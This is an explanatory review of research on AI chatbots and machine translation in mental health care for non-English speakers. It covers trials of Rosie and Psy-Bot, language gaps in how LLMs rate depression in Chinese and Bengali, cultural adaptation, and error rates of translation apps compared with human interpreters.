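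This design makes invented answers less likely and lets a mother check where an answer came from. But the highlighting can be wrong, because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. "Give a two-month-old water" and "Don't give a two-month-old water" share nearly all their words, so the system might highlight the wrong one. Of the 14 women who answered a question about the links, ten had opened them only a few times or never.

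The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the researchers ran on a university server, so the women's questions didn't go to an outside AI company. That might matter to someone worried about her immigration status. But the software did alert the study's staff if a woman used a word on a list of danger signs, such as suicide or bleeding. In those cases it also skipped the LLM and showed her a fixed message about emergency help.

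#### What happened to the mothers

The researchers randomly assigned 15 women to receive Rosie and the other 15 to receive a children's book each month. After three months, anxiety and stress had fallen significantly in the Rosie group, but the two groups did not differ significantly on anything the researchers measured.

| Average change over three months | Rosie | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.0 | −1.5 |
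| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Perceived stress | −12.2 | −4.6 |

Anxiety fell by two points among mothers given Rosie, but it also fell by a point and a half among mothers who got only picture books, perhaps because caring for a baby gets easier over the first months or because people answer a questionnaire differently the second time. That leaves half a point that might be due to Rosie. Because the study included so few women, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 2.9 points in Rosie's favour to 1.8 points against it. The difference in stress looks more promising, but it could also be due to chance.

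Most of the women weren't anxious or depressed at the start. The average GAD-7 score was 3.3 in the Rosie group and 3.9 in the book group, both in the minimal range. A woman who starts at 3 can't improve by more than three points. Norell and colleagues cite an earlier online course for English- and Spanish-speaking mothers from 23 countries. Overall, the course reduced postpartum depression no more than a brochure did, but it helped the mothers who were most vulnerable to it. A larger trial of Rosie should recruit mothers with symptoms.

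The usage figures are hard to interpret because the researchers paid women to ask questions. Women in the Rosie group earned 50 cents for each health question, up to $50, and the most active fifth won a set of books. They asked 41 questions on average, worth about $20, and two-thirds used the question feature at least weekly. Some surely wanted the answers, but a clinic that offered Rosie without payment should expect fewer questions.

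A larger trial should look more closely at two results. One woman's PHQ-9 score rose from 4 to 12 while she had access to Rosie, high enough to call for further assessment. Babies in the Rosie group also had a median of 52% of their recommended check-ups, compared with 94% in the book group. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the groups differed at the start, with more of the Rosie women still pregnant. But a mother who feels a chatbot has answered her questions might see less reason to visit the doctor.

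### What new immigrants wanted from a chatbot

Tepeyac Community Health Center in Denver, Colorado, serves many low-income, Spanish-speaking people who have recently arrived. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* (Haroz, Goklish and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers began adapting text-message chatbots for its patients. The chatbots were for cancer screening and managing conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, so the project provides no evidence about therapy. Its lessons about design could still help people who build mental health chatbots.

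Before changing the programs, the researchers interviewed 18 clients of two local services that offer health checks to people visiting a consulate. They asked whether the clients knew what a chatbot was, what they thought of it and what would encourage them to use one. Their answers led to four requirements. The chatbot had to be in Spanish and carry the name of a healthcare organisation, so that people would trust it. It had to offer prompts and shortcuts, so that they would understand how it worked and type less. Its content had to feel relevant to their lives.

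Several of these requirements favour a scripted chatbot over an LLM with an empty text box. Tapping a reply is easier for someone who finds writing hard, though an LLM could also offer buttons or accept speech. In mental health, the clinic's name may reassure a patient who already trusts the clinic, but someone who avoids clinics out of shame may prefer a program with no connection to one. In Jordan, users valued the chatbot's anonymity. But Dardas and colleagues also interviewed people from charities, government and universities, and one interviewee said they would never let their own child use a program whose administrators were anonymous.

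### A counsellor abroad

Spanish speakers can also talk by video with mental health professionals in Latin America through Sanarai, a company founded in 2020. A 50-minute session cost $49 at the time of the study by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues. The professionals have at least a master's degree and five years of clinical experience, but they are licensed in their own countries. Sanarai tells users that its sessions aren't therapy in the US sense. Its professionals don't diagnose or prescribe, and the company doesn't take insurance.

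By September 2024, 6,163 people had used Sanarai, and 94% of them had scheduled a first appointment within a week, far sooner than the callers in California could have seen a prescriber. About 63% of users came back after their first appointment. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report an average of nearly nine sessions, which would cost about $440 at the full individual price. That is cheap for private care in the United States but still a lot for someone on a low wage.

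The study can't show that the sessions made anyone better, because it had no control group and didn't measure symptoms. Satisfaction averaged 4.9 out of 5, but only 22% of users answered the survey, and people who disliked their first session had little reason to respond. Sanarai's own executives conducted the 30 interviews. Two of the four authors were close to the company's work, although the lead author, from the University of California, Berkeley, did the analysis independently.

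Sanarai and the work with Afghan helpers in Jakarta both addressed the shortage of therapists by finding people who already spoke the language. A chatbot could let these people help more clients in the same hours. A counsellor in Bogotá who sees a client every other week instead of weekly could set exercises for the client to do with a Spanish-language chatbot between sessions, and the client would pay for half as many sessions. Neither STARS nor Rosie can show how this compares with weekly sessions without a chatbot, but researchers could test it.

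## Do chatbots judge and respond equally well in every language?

Chatbots probably don't judge and respond equally well in every language. In tests published in 2026, two LLMs underestimated depression more often when posts were in Chinese instead of English, and three others gave advice in Bengali that fitted the culture less well than psychologists' advice did. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the gaps. None of the studies measured whether patients fared worse because of the language they used.

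### Three causes of unequal performance

People in Bangladesh may describe distress as *manoshik chap*. The phrase translates as "tension" but can have economic, social and spiritual meanings, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI for mental health*. An LLM that treats it as a synonym for anxiety can misinterpret the whole situation.

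Suppose Rina, a Bangladeshi immigrant in London, tells a chatbot in Bengali that she has had *manoshik chap* (mental pressure) since her husband lost his job. The chatbot could respond badly for three reasons.

- The model may have learned from too little Bengali text, particularly about mental health. It may then misread her sentence or reply in stiff, bookish Bengali.
- The text may carry attitudes that the model reproduces. If many of the writers treated mental illness as shameful, the chatbot may advise Rina to be patient and keep the matter in the family.
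- The phrase is an idiom of distress that matches no diagnosis. The model may know every word and still offer a breathing exercise for anxiety, when Rina is mostly worried about the rent.

More Bengali training text would help with the first problem, but it might not help with the second, because the extra text could contain the same attitudes. To solve the third, the chatbot would have to ask Rina what she means by *manoshik chap*, as a good therapist would. Other languages present the same problem. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) describes Indian patients whose metaphors for distress have no direct equivalent in English or in clinical vocabulary.

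### The same posts in English and Chinese

The most careful comparison of two languages is Xu and Hu's *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave matched English and Chinese prompts to GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

First, the models answered questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma. In one, people rate how far they agree that seeing a therapist would make them feel inferior. An LLM doesn't see a therapist, so its score only indicates which attitudes its answers tend to express. GPT-4o's answers were more stigmatising in Chinese on all seven measures, and Qwen3's were on six.

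Next, the models read conversations about a fictional person with mental health difficulties and decided whether each contained stigmatising content. Finally, they rated social media posts as showing minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression.

| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stigma about seeking help (1 to 5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
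| Stigma on a scale for health professionals (1 to 5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Stigmatising conversations detected | 47% | 43% | 55% | 44% |
| Posts underestimated in this language only | 11 | 43 | 17 | 46 |

To measure mistakes about depression, Xu and Hu numbered the four levels from 0 (minimal) to 3 (severe) and calculated a signed error, which is the model's rating minus the correct one. A negative error means that the model underestimated the depression. For example, take a post that the dataset labels severe:

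With an English prompt, the model outputs "severe", so the error is 3 − 3 = 0, but with a Chinese prompt it outputs "moderate", so the error is 2 − 3 = −1.

This post would count as one the model underestimated only in Chinese. Both models made this mistake most clearly with moderate and severe cases, where it could do the most harm. A service that used such ratings to decide whom to call first might leave a severely depressed Chinese speaker waiting.

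GPT-4o made 32 more underestimates and 19 fewer overestimates in Chinese than in English. These changes mostly cancelled out in its overall accuracy, which was 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, so accuracy figures alone would have hidden the problem. GPT-4o was also wrong about more than half the posts in both languages, so nobody should rely on its ratings in either.

#### Why Chinese is an informative choice

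Having less text to learn from is the obvious explanation when an LLM does worse in Bengali than in English, but it is much less convincing for Chinese, because LLMs learn from enormous amounts of Chinese text. A consistent gap between English and Chinese therefore makes it more likely that attitudes in the text play a part. Qwen3's results also suggest this. Qwen3 comes from a Chinese company and should have had plenty of Chinese text, yet its ability to detect stigma fell by 11 percentage points in Chinese, compared with 4 for GPT-4o.

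Xu and Hu can't prove that attitudes are the cause, since nobody traced the answers back to the training text. Companies may also do more to correct their models' behaviour in English. Several questions ask what "most people" think about mental illness, so a higher stigma score on those could be accurate if stigma is more common in Chinese-speaking societies. But both models' answers were also more stigmatising in Chinese on questions about the respondent's own view, such as whether depression is a sign of weakness, where that explanation doesn't apply.

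The statistical evidence from the questionnaires is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked each question 100 times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. Their significance tests seem to treat every repetition as a separate observation, but 100 nearly identical answers provide little more information than one. On one questionnaire, GPT-4o's small difference between the languages reversed when the researchers let its answers vary more.

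The depression results are more relevant to care, but software had translated the Chinese posts from English, and a clumsy translation might make distress sound milder. The researchers tried a second translation method and again found more underestimates in Chinese, though the size of the effect varied. They didn't test posts that Chinese speakers had written. Someone who describes depression as a tight chest and constant tiredness might be even harder for the models to assess.

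### Languages with less training text

In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models detected depression or suicidal thoughts in eight sets of posts originally written in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish or Thai. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash, LLaMA 3.2, Gemma 2, Ministral and R1. The researchers gave each model an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of relevant posts that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

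With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.78 in Bengali and 0.75 in Spanish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.85 and 0.69. These scores don't show that the models understand Bengali better than Spanish, because the Bengali posts were about depression, the Spanish posts were about suicide, and different people labelled them using different methods. To compare languages fairly, researchers need the same content in each, as in the Chinese study.

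Raihan and colleagues also had software translate every post into English and back into its original language. All seven models then did worse with the simple prompt. The researchers conclude that the damage depends on the language, but their results don't support this. On each of the eight datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.06, R1 lost 0.15, and LLaMA 3.2 and Ministral each lost 0.18. Real measurements on such different datasets would hardly ever be so uniform. Someone should check these figures before developers use them to decide which languages they can safely translate.

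Translation can also help. *Lost without translation* (2025) tested whether software could group phrases from Indian languages by the mood they expressed, such as depression or mania. The software did better when Gemini or a human first translated the phrases into English. This needn't contradict the damage from translating posts there and back, because here each phrase went through one good translation and the software then worked in English. But the best result came from translating the English into Chinese and using a Chinese model, and models specialised in Indian languages did poorly, so the choice of model may have mattered as much as the language.

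#### Invented patients with a new nationality

Real therapy conversations are private, so developers often generate artificial ones to train and test chatbots. They give an LLM a persona, a description of an invented patient with a known severity of depression. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) asked whether developers can turn an American persona into a Bangladeshi one just by changing the nationality and language.

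Researchers made Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi versions of 12 personas that earlier work had validated in English. GPT-4o mini, playing a therapist, interviewed each persona in its language. Five models then read the conversations in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. The percentages leave out pairs that a model rated as a tie.

| Model that judged the pairs | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
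|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every model did best in English. For the two large models at the top, the gap was only a few pairs. GPT-4o mini judged 63 of 66 pairs correctly in English and 61 in Bengali. The small models had much more trouble, and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance in Bengali.

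Xu and Abdullah note that the conversations may have been less realistic outside English, or the models may have been worse at judging them. No clinician or native speaker checked the conversations. However, the large models got about nine in ten Bengali pairs right, so those conversations must have contained usable signs of severity. Poor judgement therefore probably explains much of the small models' trouble with Bengali.

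That matters to organisations that run a small model on their own computers for privacy, as Rosie's makers did with Llama 3.1 8B. Those that want to do so in Bengali or Hindi may have to accept much poorer judgement. Xu and Abdullah didn't test Spanish.

### Advice in fluent Bengali

A model can write excellent Bengali and still give advice that doesn't suit a Bangladeshi family. For *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026), Faria, Moin and colleagues collected 625 real problems from Facebook posts, a Bangladeshi television programme and student questionnaires. Licensed psychologists answered 188 of them, and GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the rest.

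| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Psychologists | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear language | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Emotional sensitivity | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

All three models scored highest for clear language and lowest for cultural appropriateness. This combination is risky because people tend to trust advice that is well written in their own language. The models' instructions also included help that an ordinary user wouldn't think to provide, such as examples of psychologists' answers and directions to consider Bangladeshi traditions, religion and family relationships.

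But another LLM, Grok 4, scored the answers. Psychologists reviewed the answers it accepted, but a model may share the cultural blind spots of the models it grades. The psychologists and the LLMs also answered different problems, which may explain some of the gap.

In *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, Hasan, SP and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing local knowledge. They worked with para-counsellors, who have a few weeks' training and provide much of the front-line support in Bangladesh. The team and local experts used 69 of the para-counsellors' cases to build a knowledge graph, a map in which arrows connect causes, effects and possible help. One chain leads from money troubles to lost sleep and then to a belief that a spirit is responsible. For a client like Rina, the graph could direct the LLM towards debt and work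 as well as worry.

The researchers first let four LLMs look up similar cases, then gave them the graph instead. Psychologists, psychiatrists, public health researchers and a person who had experienced mental illness rated the answers from 1 (best) to 5.

| Model | With similar cases | With the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
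| Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 | 2.4 |

All four models improved with the graph, and even the weakest came close to the best models without it. Raters from the same professions had helped to build the graph, so they may have preferred answers that resembled their own advice. Sixty-nine cases also can't represent a whole country, let alone Bangladeshis in London. The models remained weakest at considering family and economic circumstances, which *manoshik chap* may refer to.

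The team now has a $1.8 million grant to build and test an AI assistant for para-counsellors. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the assistant will help them prepare for sessions and think about what clients have told them, but it will never talk to clients. A para-counsellor who knows the neighbourhood can reject a bad suggestion. A refugee organisation with bilingual staff but no therapist could use a similar tool.

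### What cultural adaptation changes

Cultural adaptation goes beyond translation and can change almost everything about a treatment. One widely used framework, which Bernal and colleagues originally developed for Hispanic patients, has eight parts: language, persons, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. For example, a Chinese student might think, "If I see a counsellor, my parents will lose face." A standard thought record might lead her to argue against this thought, even though it could be true. In an adapted exercise, she might acknowledge the risk and look for support that wouldn't embarrass her family.

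In *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this framework to build Psy-Bot, a CBT chatbot for Chinese students. They consulted three experts and ten students. Psy-Bot's messages were more indirect than is usual in Western therapy, used Chinese idioms, and took account of family harmony and the fear of losing face. The chatbot was mostly scripted, with about 70% of its replies fixed, 20% based on templates and 10% newly generated.

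The researchers randomly assigned 50 students to Psy-Bot for seven days and 50 to a waiting list. Depression improved by 0.71 standard deviations more with Psy-Bot (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 1.1). Loneliness improved by 0.60 more, but there was no significant benefit for anxiety. Of the 50 Psy-Bot users, 47 completed every session.

Those are good results for one week, but the researchers compared Psy-Bot with a waiting list and didn't check whether the benefit lasted. The registration number suggests that they registered the trial in 2025, after submitting the paper in June 2024. Registration that late can't show that they stuck to their original plan. Most importantly for questions about culture, no group used an unadapted version of Psy-Bot, so the students might have improved just as much with a plain translation of a Western chatbot. They were also living in China, so the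 result may not apply to Chinese students in Manchester.

#### Can AI do the adapting?

Adaptation takes time, which is one reason many programmes exist in only a few languages. *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (Demetry et al., 2026) compared AI with a psychologist from Syria who lives in Sweden. Both translated two Swedish CBT exercises into Arabic and adapted them using the eight-part framework. The psychologist needed four and a half hours.

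The researchers then asked 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants, refugees and their adult children, mostly in Sweden and Denmark, to rate the texts without knowing who had written them. Each person rated two texts. In the first round they rated the AI's versions as more culturally relevant, but in the second there was no difference. They found both kinds about equally acceptable.

This is encouraging for organisations that can't afford a specialist for each language, because they could have an LLM write the first draft and pay a psychologist to correct it. But the comparison included only one psychologist, and people can like a text that doesn't help them. About 74% of the raters had a university degree, so we can infer little from the results about refugees who find reading difficult.

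Even careful adaptation doesn't guarantee that people will use a programme. *Individually Tailored and Culturally Adapted Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Arabic-Speaking Youths* (2024) describes an online course for young refugees and immigrants in Sweden. So many dropped out that the researchers couldn't analyse whether it worked. They recommended simpler content, better recruitment and changes to the cultural adaptation.

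### Mixed languages, dialect and speech

Tests usually use one language at a time, but immigrants often mix languages. In one message, Rina might write about her job in English and her mother's death in Bengali. Xu and Abdullah recommend testing chatbots with bilingual patients because people may switch languages depending on the emotion they are describing. A chatbot that handles each language well could still miss how the two parts of the message are connected.

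Many people also type Bengali, Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, often because it is quicker on a phone. There is no single correct spelling, so *manoshik chap* may appear as *manosik chaap*. *Lost without translation* included phrases in Latin letters as well as in Indian scripts, and developers should do the same when they test a chatbot.

Dialect causes a similar problem. Arabic speakers learn a formal standard language at school but speak and text in dialects that differ greatly between Morocco and Syria. A Moroccan may understand a reply in formal Arabic but find it official and impersonal. Spanish varies less, but Michelle Correa, the Californian who uses ChatGPT between therapy sessions, found that it lost the meaning of her Mexican slang.

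People who can't read or write easily may need a chatbot they can talk to. Speech adds another source of error, because software must first recognise the words. In Spanish, *no quiero seguir viviendo así* means "I don't want to go on living like this". If the software misses the last word, the sentence becomes "I don't want to go on living", which is far more alarming. Speaking is also less private than typing for someone who shares a room.

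A clinic could run its own test of a current chatbot before recommending it. A bilingual clinician would write perhaps 20 messages the way local patients write, including slang, idioms and mixed languages, along with English versions. Other bilingual clinicians would then compare the chatbot's replies to the two versions. The messages should describe both mild and severe distress, so that the test also catches a chatbot that treats everyone as severely ill.

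## Can AI translate between a therapist and a client?

AI can translate simple exchanges in a clinic, particularly in Spanish, but nobody has shown that it can translate a whole course of therapy. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate on doctors' recorded speech. It changed the clinical meaning of a third of the passages, while human interpreters did so in about one in twenty. Alternatively, the client could talk with a chatbot in their own language between sessions, and the therapist could read a translated summary. That avoids some problems of live translation, but researchers don't seem to have tested it with patients.

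### Therapy through a human interpreter

Therapy through a trained interpreter seems to work about as well as therapy without one, although most of the evidence comes from traumatised refugees. *Building trust and relationship across language barriers* cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials with adult refugees, which found no difference in results between trials with and without interpreters. *A balancing act*, an interview study with therapists, reports that almost all studies have found the same. In the one exception, refugees who had CBT through an interpreter improved less in PTSD, depression and anxiety. The researchers suggest that a third person in the room may weaken the relationship between therapist and patient.

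These comparisons can't isolate the interpreter's effect. Patients who need one have often arrived more recently and may still be waiting for an asylum decision, so they might have improved less anyway. Researchers can't assign someone who speaks no German to therapy in German without an interpreter, but they could randomly assign patients to either an interpreter or a therapist who speaks their language.

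A therapist who speaks the client's language would probably do better than one relying on AI translation. *Speaking the Self* cites a meta-analysis in which therapy in the client's mother tongue was on average twice as effective as therapy in English for people whose first language wasn't English. But the meta-analysis didn't make that comparison with therapy through an interpreter, and therapists who speak a client's language often share the client's culture too, which may explain some of the difference.

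A good interpreter does more than translate words. In *Challenges and facilitators in treating unaccompanied young refugees with posttraumatic stress disorder*, therapists valued accuracy, transparency and empathy in interpreters, but some saw problems when interpreter and patient grew too close. The study recommends teaching interpreters why trauma therapy asks patients to retell what happened. Otherwise, an interpreter who thinks a question about the trauma is cruel might soften it.

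Many patients don't get that kind of interpreter. Nasir recounts the case of Fatma, who had to interpret at a child-protection hearing with little notice and no briefing. When the decision went against the parents, they blamed her, and she had no supervisor to talk to. *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*, a study from Qatar, found that an interpreter's presence could increase mistrust, particularly in patients with paranoia. *Work-related distress among interpreters working in interpreter-mediated psychotherapy* (2026) reports that trained interpreters are so scarce for some languages and dialects that untrained people fill in. The realistic alternative to a translation app may therefore be a relative or no interpreter at all.

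### How live speech translation works

Most translation apps process speech in stages. Suppose a therapist says to a client, "You don't have to forgive him to feel better."

1. Recognition software turns the sound into English text. "Don't" is a short word, and if the software misses it, the sentence tells the client that she has to forgive a man who hurt her.
2. Translation software turns the text into the client's language. For Spanish, it must choose between the familiar and the polite "you", which English doesn't distinguish.
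3. A synthetic voice reads the translation aloud. If it stresses the wrong word, a gentle remark can sound like an order.

Each stage works on the previous stage's output, so errors accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage preserves the clinical meaning of a statement 95% of the time and that errors are independent. All three stages would preserve it 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 of the time, so the meaning of about one statement in seven would be distorted. Ten statements in a row would all come through intact only about a fifth of the time.

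In practice, errors aren't independent. A strong accent may cause errors at every stage, while a good translation model can sometimes use context to correct a misheard word. People can correct errors too. The client might object that the therapist said the opposite last week, but she might be too polite to argue.

### Error rates by language

Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages from recorded clinic visits, including the doctors' hesitations. In early 2026, a researcher read them to Google Translate's voice mode, and interpreters translated the same passages. Professional translators then put the translations back into English. A clinician who didn't know which versions came from the app judged whether the errors mattered medically.

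| Clinically wrong passages, out of 14 | Google Translate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 (14%) | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 (14%) | 1 (7%) |
| Amharic | 4 (29%) | 3 (21%) |
| Arabic | 5 (36%) | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 (50%) | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 (57%) | 0 |

The overall gap is large, but the figures for single languages are rough, since one passage changes a language's result by seven percentage points. The Amharic interpreter's three errors may not be typical of other Amharic interpreters. Translating the passages back into English could also have introduced some errors. The passages averaged 79 words, and a doctor who paused after every sentence might get better results from the app. It is unclear why the researchers counted eight Burmese passages as clinically wrong but only four as linguistically wrong.

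A purpose-built app did better in Spanish. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an app from the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston that corrects its transcript of speech before translating it, using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of scripted ear, nose and throat appointments without being told which translations were human.

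| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | LingualAI | Certified interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct terms | 4.75 | 4.81 |
| Meaning | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 4.49 | 4.89 |
| Fluency | 3.72 | 4.86 |
| Confidence in using it clinically | 4.22 | 4.82 |

The app came close to the interpreters on terms and meaning. It was weakest in how it spoke, which would matter more in therapy than in an appointment about nasal rinses. The test was also easy because actors followed a script and didn't interrupt each other or cry. The institution that built the app also ran the study, and the raters often disagreed.

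LingualAI took 9.7 seconds on average to translate a message. If therapist and client exchanged 100 messages in a 50-minute session, they would spend 16 minutes waiting. Human interpreters also take time, since they usually repeat everything in the other language, and they cost far more. Singh and colleagues estimated that ten minutes of interpreting by phone or video costs $6.90 to $10.60, compared with three or four cents for the app. At those rates, interpreting a weekly 50-minute session costs $35 to $53 a week.

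The evidence from mental health care is much weaker. *Multilingualism in mental health care* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Google Translate made critical errors translating mental health information from English into Arabic. Most of the other evidence comes from interviews. *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers* (Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 175 patients, relatives, clinicians, interpreters and experts in Germany, South Africa, Romania, the Netherlands and China. It found apps useful for details such as a date of birth, but poor at conveying emotion. One German clinician disliked passing a phone back and forth, but a patient preferred an app to having another person in the room. The interviews date from 2023 and 2024, so some complaints may no longer apply.

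*Managing Communication Challenges in Mental Health Care by Using Mobile Translation Apps* (2026) describes a more direct test planned by the same team. Twelve German-speaking clinicians will use an app called Mabel to interview actors who speak only Turkish, and the researchers will score whether the clinicians recognise the scripted condition, such as major depression. The study has no comparison group with interpreters, so it can show whether the app is usable but not whether it is good enough to replace an interpreter.

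### Negation, tone, dialect and indirect talk of suicide

A small grammatical error can reverse an instruction. In an example from Feinberg and colleagues, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The patient would no longer know to take the medicine daily. In therapy, the meaning of a sentence often depends on a negation, as in "I don't want to leave him, I want him to stop."

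A translation can get every word right and still miss the meaning that tone conveys. A client who says "I'm fine" may mean it or may be refusing to answer, and the difference is in the voice. An app that translates through text loses the tone, so the therapist may hear a cheerful "I'm fine" from a client who was close to tears. The therapist can still see the client's face, but may not know which words went with which expression.

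Written marks and dialects cause other errors. One person told Kreienbrinck and colleagues that a single mark had led an app to turn a question about religion into one about debt. This could easily happen in Arabic, where *dīn* (religion) and *dayn* (debt) look the same without vowel marks. Apps may also not support the patient's language. A German clinician said apps lacked many of the languages spoken by refugees at their workplace.

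People also talk about suicide indirectly, especially if their religion forbids it. An Arabic speaker might say, "I wish God would take me," which can express exhaustion, piety or a wish to die. Even with an accurate literal translation, a therapist who doesn't know the expression may miss the last meaning. A human interpreter can stop to explain it if the therapist has asked for such explanations beforehand. Developers could have an app flag the phrase and show its possible meanings, but an app that only translates won't provide that explanation.

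A therapist who has to use a translation app can reduce the risk of errors by asking explicit questions. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is harder to mistranslate than "Are you safe?", and asking the client to repeat the question in their own words can reveal a mistake. Singh and colleagues recommend switching to a certified interpreter when a conversation becomes emotionally sensitive or the stakes are high. Under that rule, a therapist could use the app to arrange the next appointment but would need an interpreter for most of the therapy.

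### A crisis message in 30 languages

Translation can also change how urgent a message seems. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four models on COVID-19 information in 30 languages. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and small compared with the leading commercial ones. Three translated worse from English than into it, while the fourth, X-ALMA, translated worse into English.

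The scores below are for one of the models, Aya-101. They run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the wording matches a human translation. The researchers take a score below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss.

| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 47 | 49 |
| Arabic | 25 | 36 |
| Bengali | 23 | 40 |
| Dari | 17 | 34 |
| Somali | 9 | 16 |
| Tigrinya | 5 | 27 |

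If a clinic used this model, a therapist might roughly follow a Tigrinya speaker while the client understood almost nothing of the reply. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a good translation into a language with many forms of each word can share less wording with the human version. Some other results look like mistakes. For example, a specialised translation model scored 6 from English into Latin American Spanish and 45 into Nigerian Fulfulde, although Fulfulde has far less text to learn from.

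The researchers asked the smallest version of Llama 3.2 to rate the urgency of 100 disaster scenarios, written by ChatGPT and translated by software, from "not urgent" to "critical". It rated a gas leak in a residential area as critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. Bad translations may explain some of these differences, because the translation model was also small.

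Eight graduate students also rated the scenarios, each doing half in English and half in their own language (Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi). Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that people's ratings stayed consistent across languages while the model's did not. The overall spread of the students' ratings was similar in each language, but the paper's chart of individual changes fits that claim poorly, because no scenario that the people or the model rated "critical" in English kept that rating in translation. Only the model rated the gas leak scenario in Marathi and Amharic.

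The scenarios weren't psychiatric, so the study can't show how a current commercial model would rate a message about suicide. Llama's unstable ratings are still a good reason to test this, particularly since Xu and Hu found that GPT-4o underestimated depression more often in Chinese than in English.

### A chatbot that reports to the therapist

A chatbot can exchange messages with a client in the client's language all week, then write a summary in the therapist's language. Typed messages don't go through speech recognition or a synthetic voice, and nobody has to wait for a translation during a session. The client can also read and correct the summary in their own language before the therapist gets it.

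AI translates written text fairly well in common languages. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, cites a test in which ChatGPT and Google Translate each correctly translated more than 90% of the sentences in hospital discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the figures were about 89% and 80%. But hospitals write discharge instructions to be clear, and people in distress don't write that way.

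Suppose Rina, the invented Bangladeshi client in London, has an English-speaking therapist. One night she writes to the chatbot in Bengali that she hasn't slept since Sunday, adds *ar parchi na*, and ends by saying she didn't take the tablets.

| Summary | What the therapist reads |
|---|---|
| Fluent but misleading | "Rina reports insomnia and tiredness. She has not been taking her medication." |
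| More useful | "Rina has not slept since Sunday. She wrote *ar parchi na* ('I can't take any more'), which can mean tiredness or despair. She said she didn't take 'the tablets'. She may mean prescribed medicine or an overdose she considered." |

The misleading summary contains no obvious translation error, but the LLM resolved two ambiguities without flagging them, and a therapist who can't read Bengali has no way to notice. The better summary keeps Rina's own phrase and shows what remains unclear. A message like hers shouldn't wait for the next session, however good the summary is.

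Research on medical notes gives some idea of the risks. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) examined software that listens to appointments and writes the notes. In simulated English and Spanish visits, the software copied interpreters' mistakes into the patient's record, where a later reader would have no reason to doubt them. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025), psychiatric records translated from Korean into English contained about two errors per 250 words. Reviewers considered none of the errors clinically important, but professionals, not clients, had written those records.

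*A multilingual mobile application for digital mental health support* (Sweidan, Darabkh and Aljounide, 2026) describes REWAA, an app from the University of Jordan that has some of the parts needed to translate between a therapist and a client. It has an Arabic and English interface for patients and a separate one for therapists. Its chatbot uses GPT-4o mini and replies in whichever of the two languages the patient writes in. Patients can choose a licensed therapist, send messages and book video sessions, and therapists can keep notes and reports.

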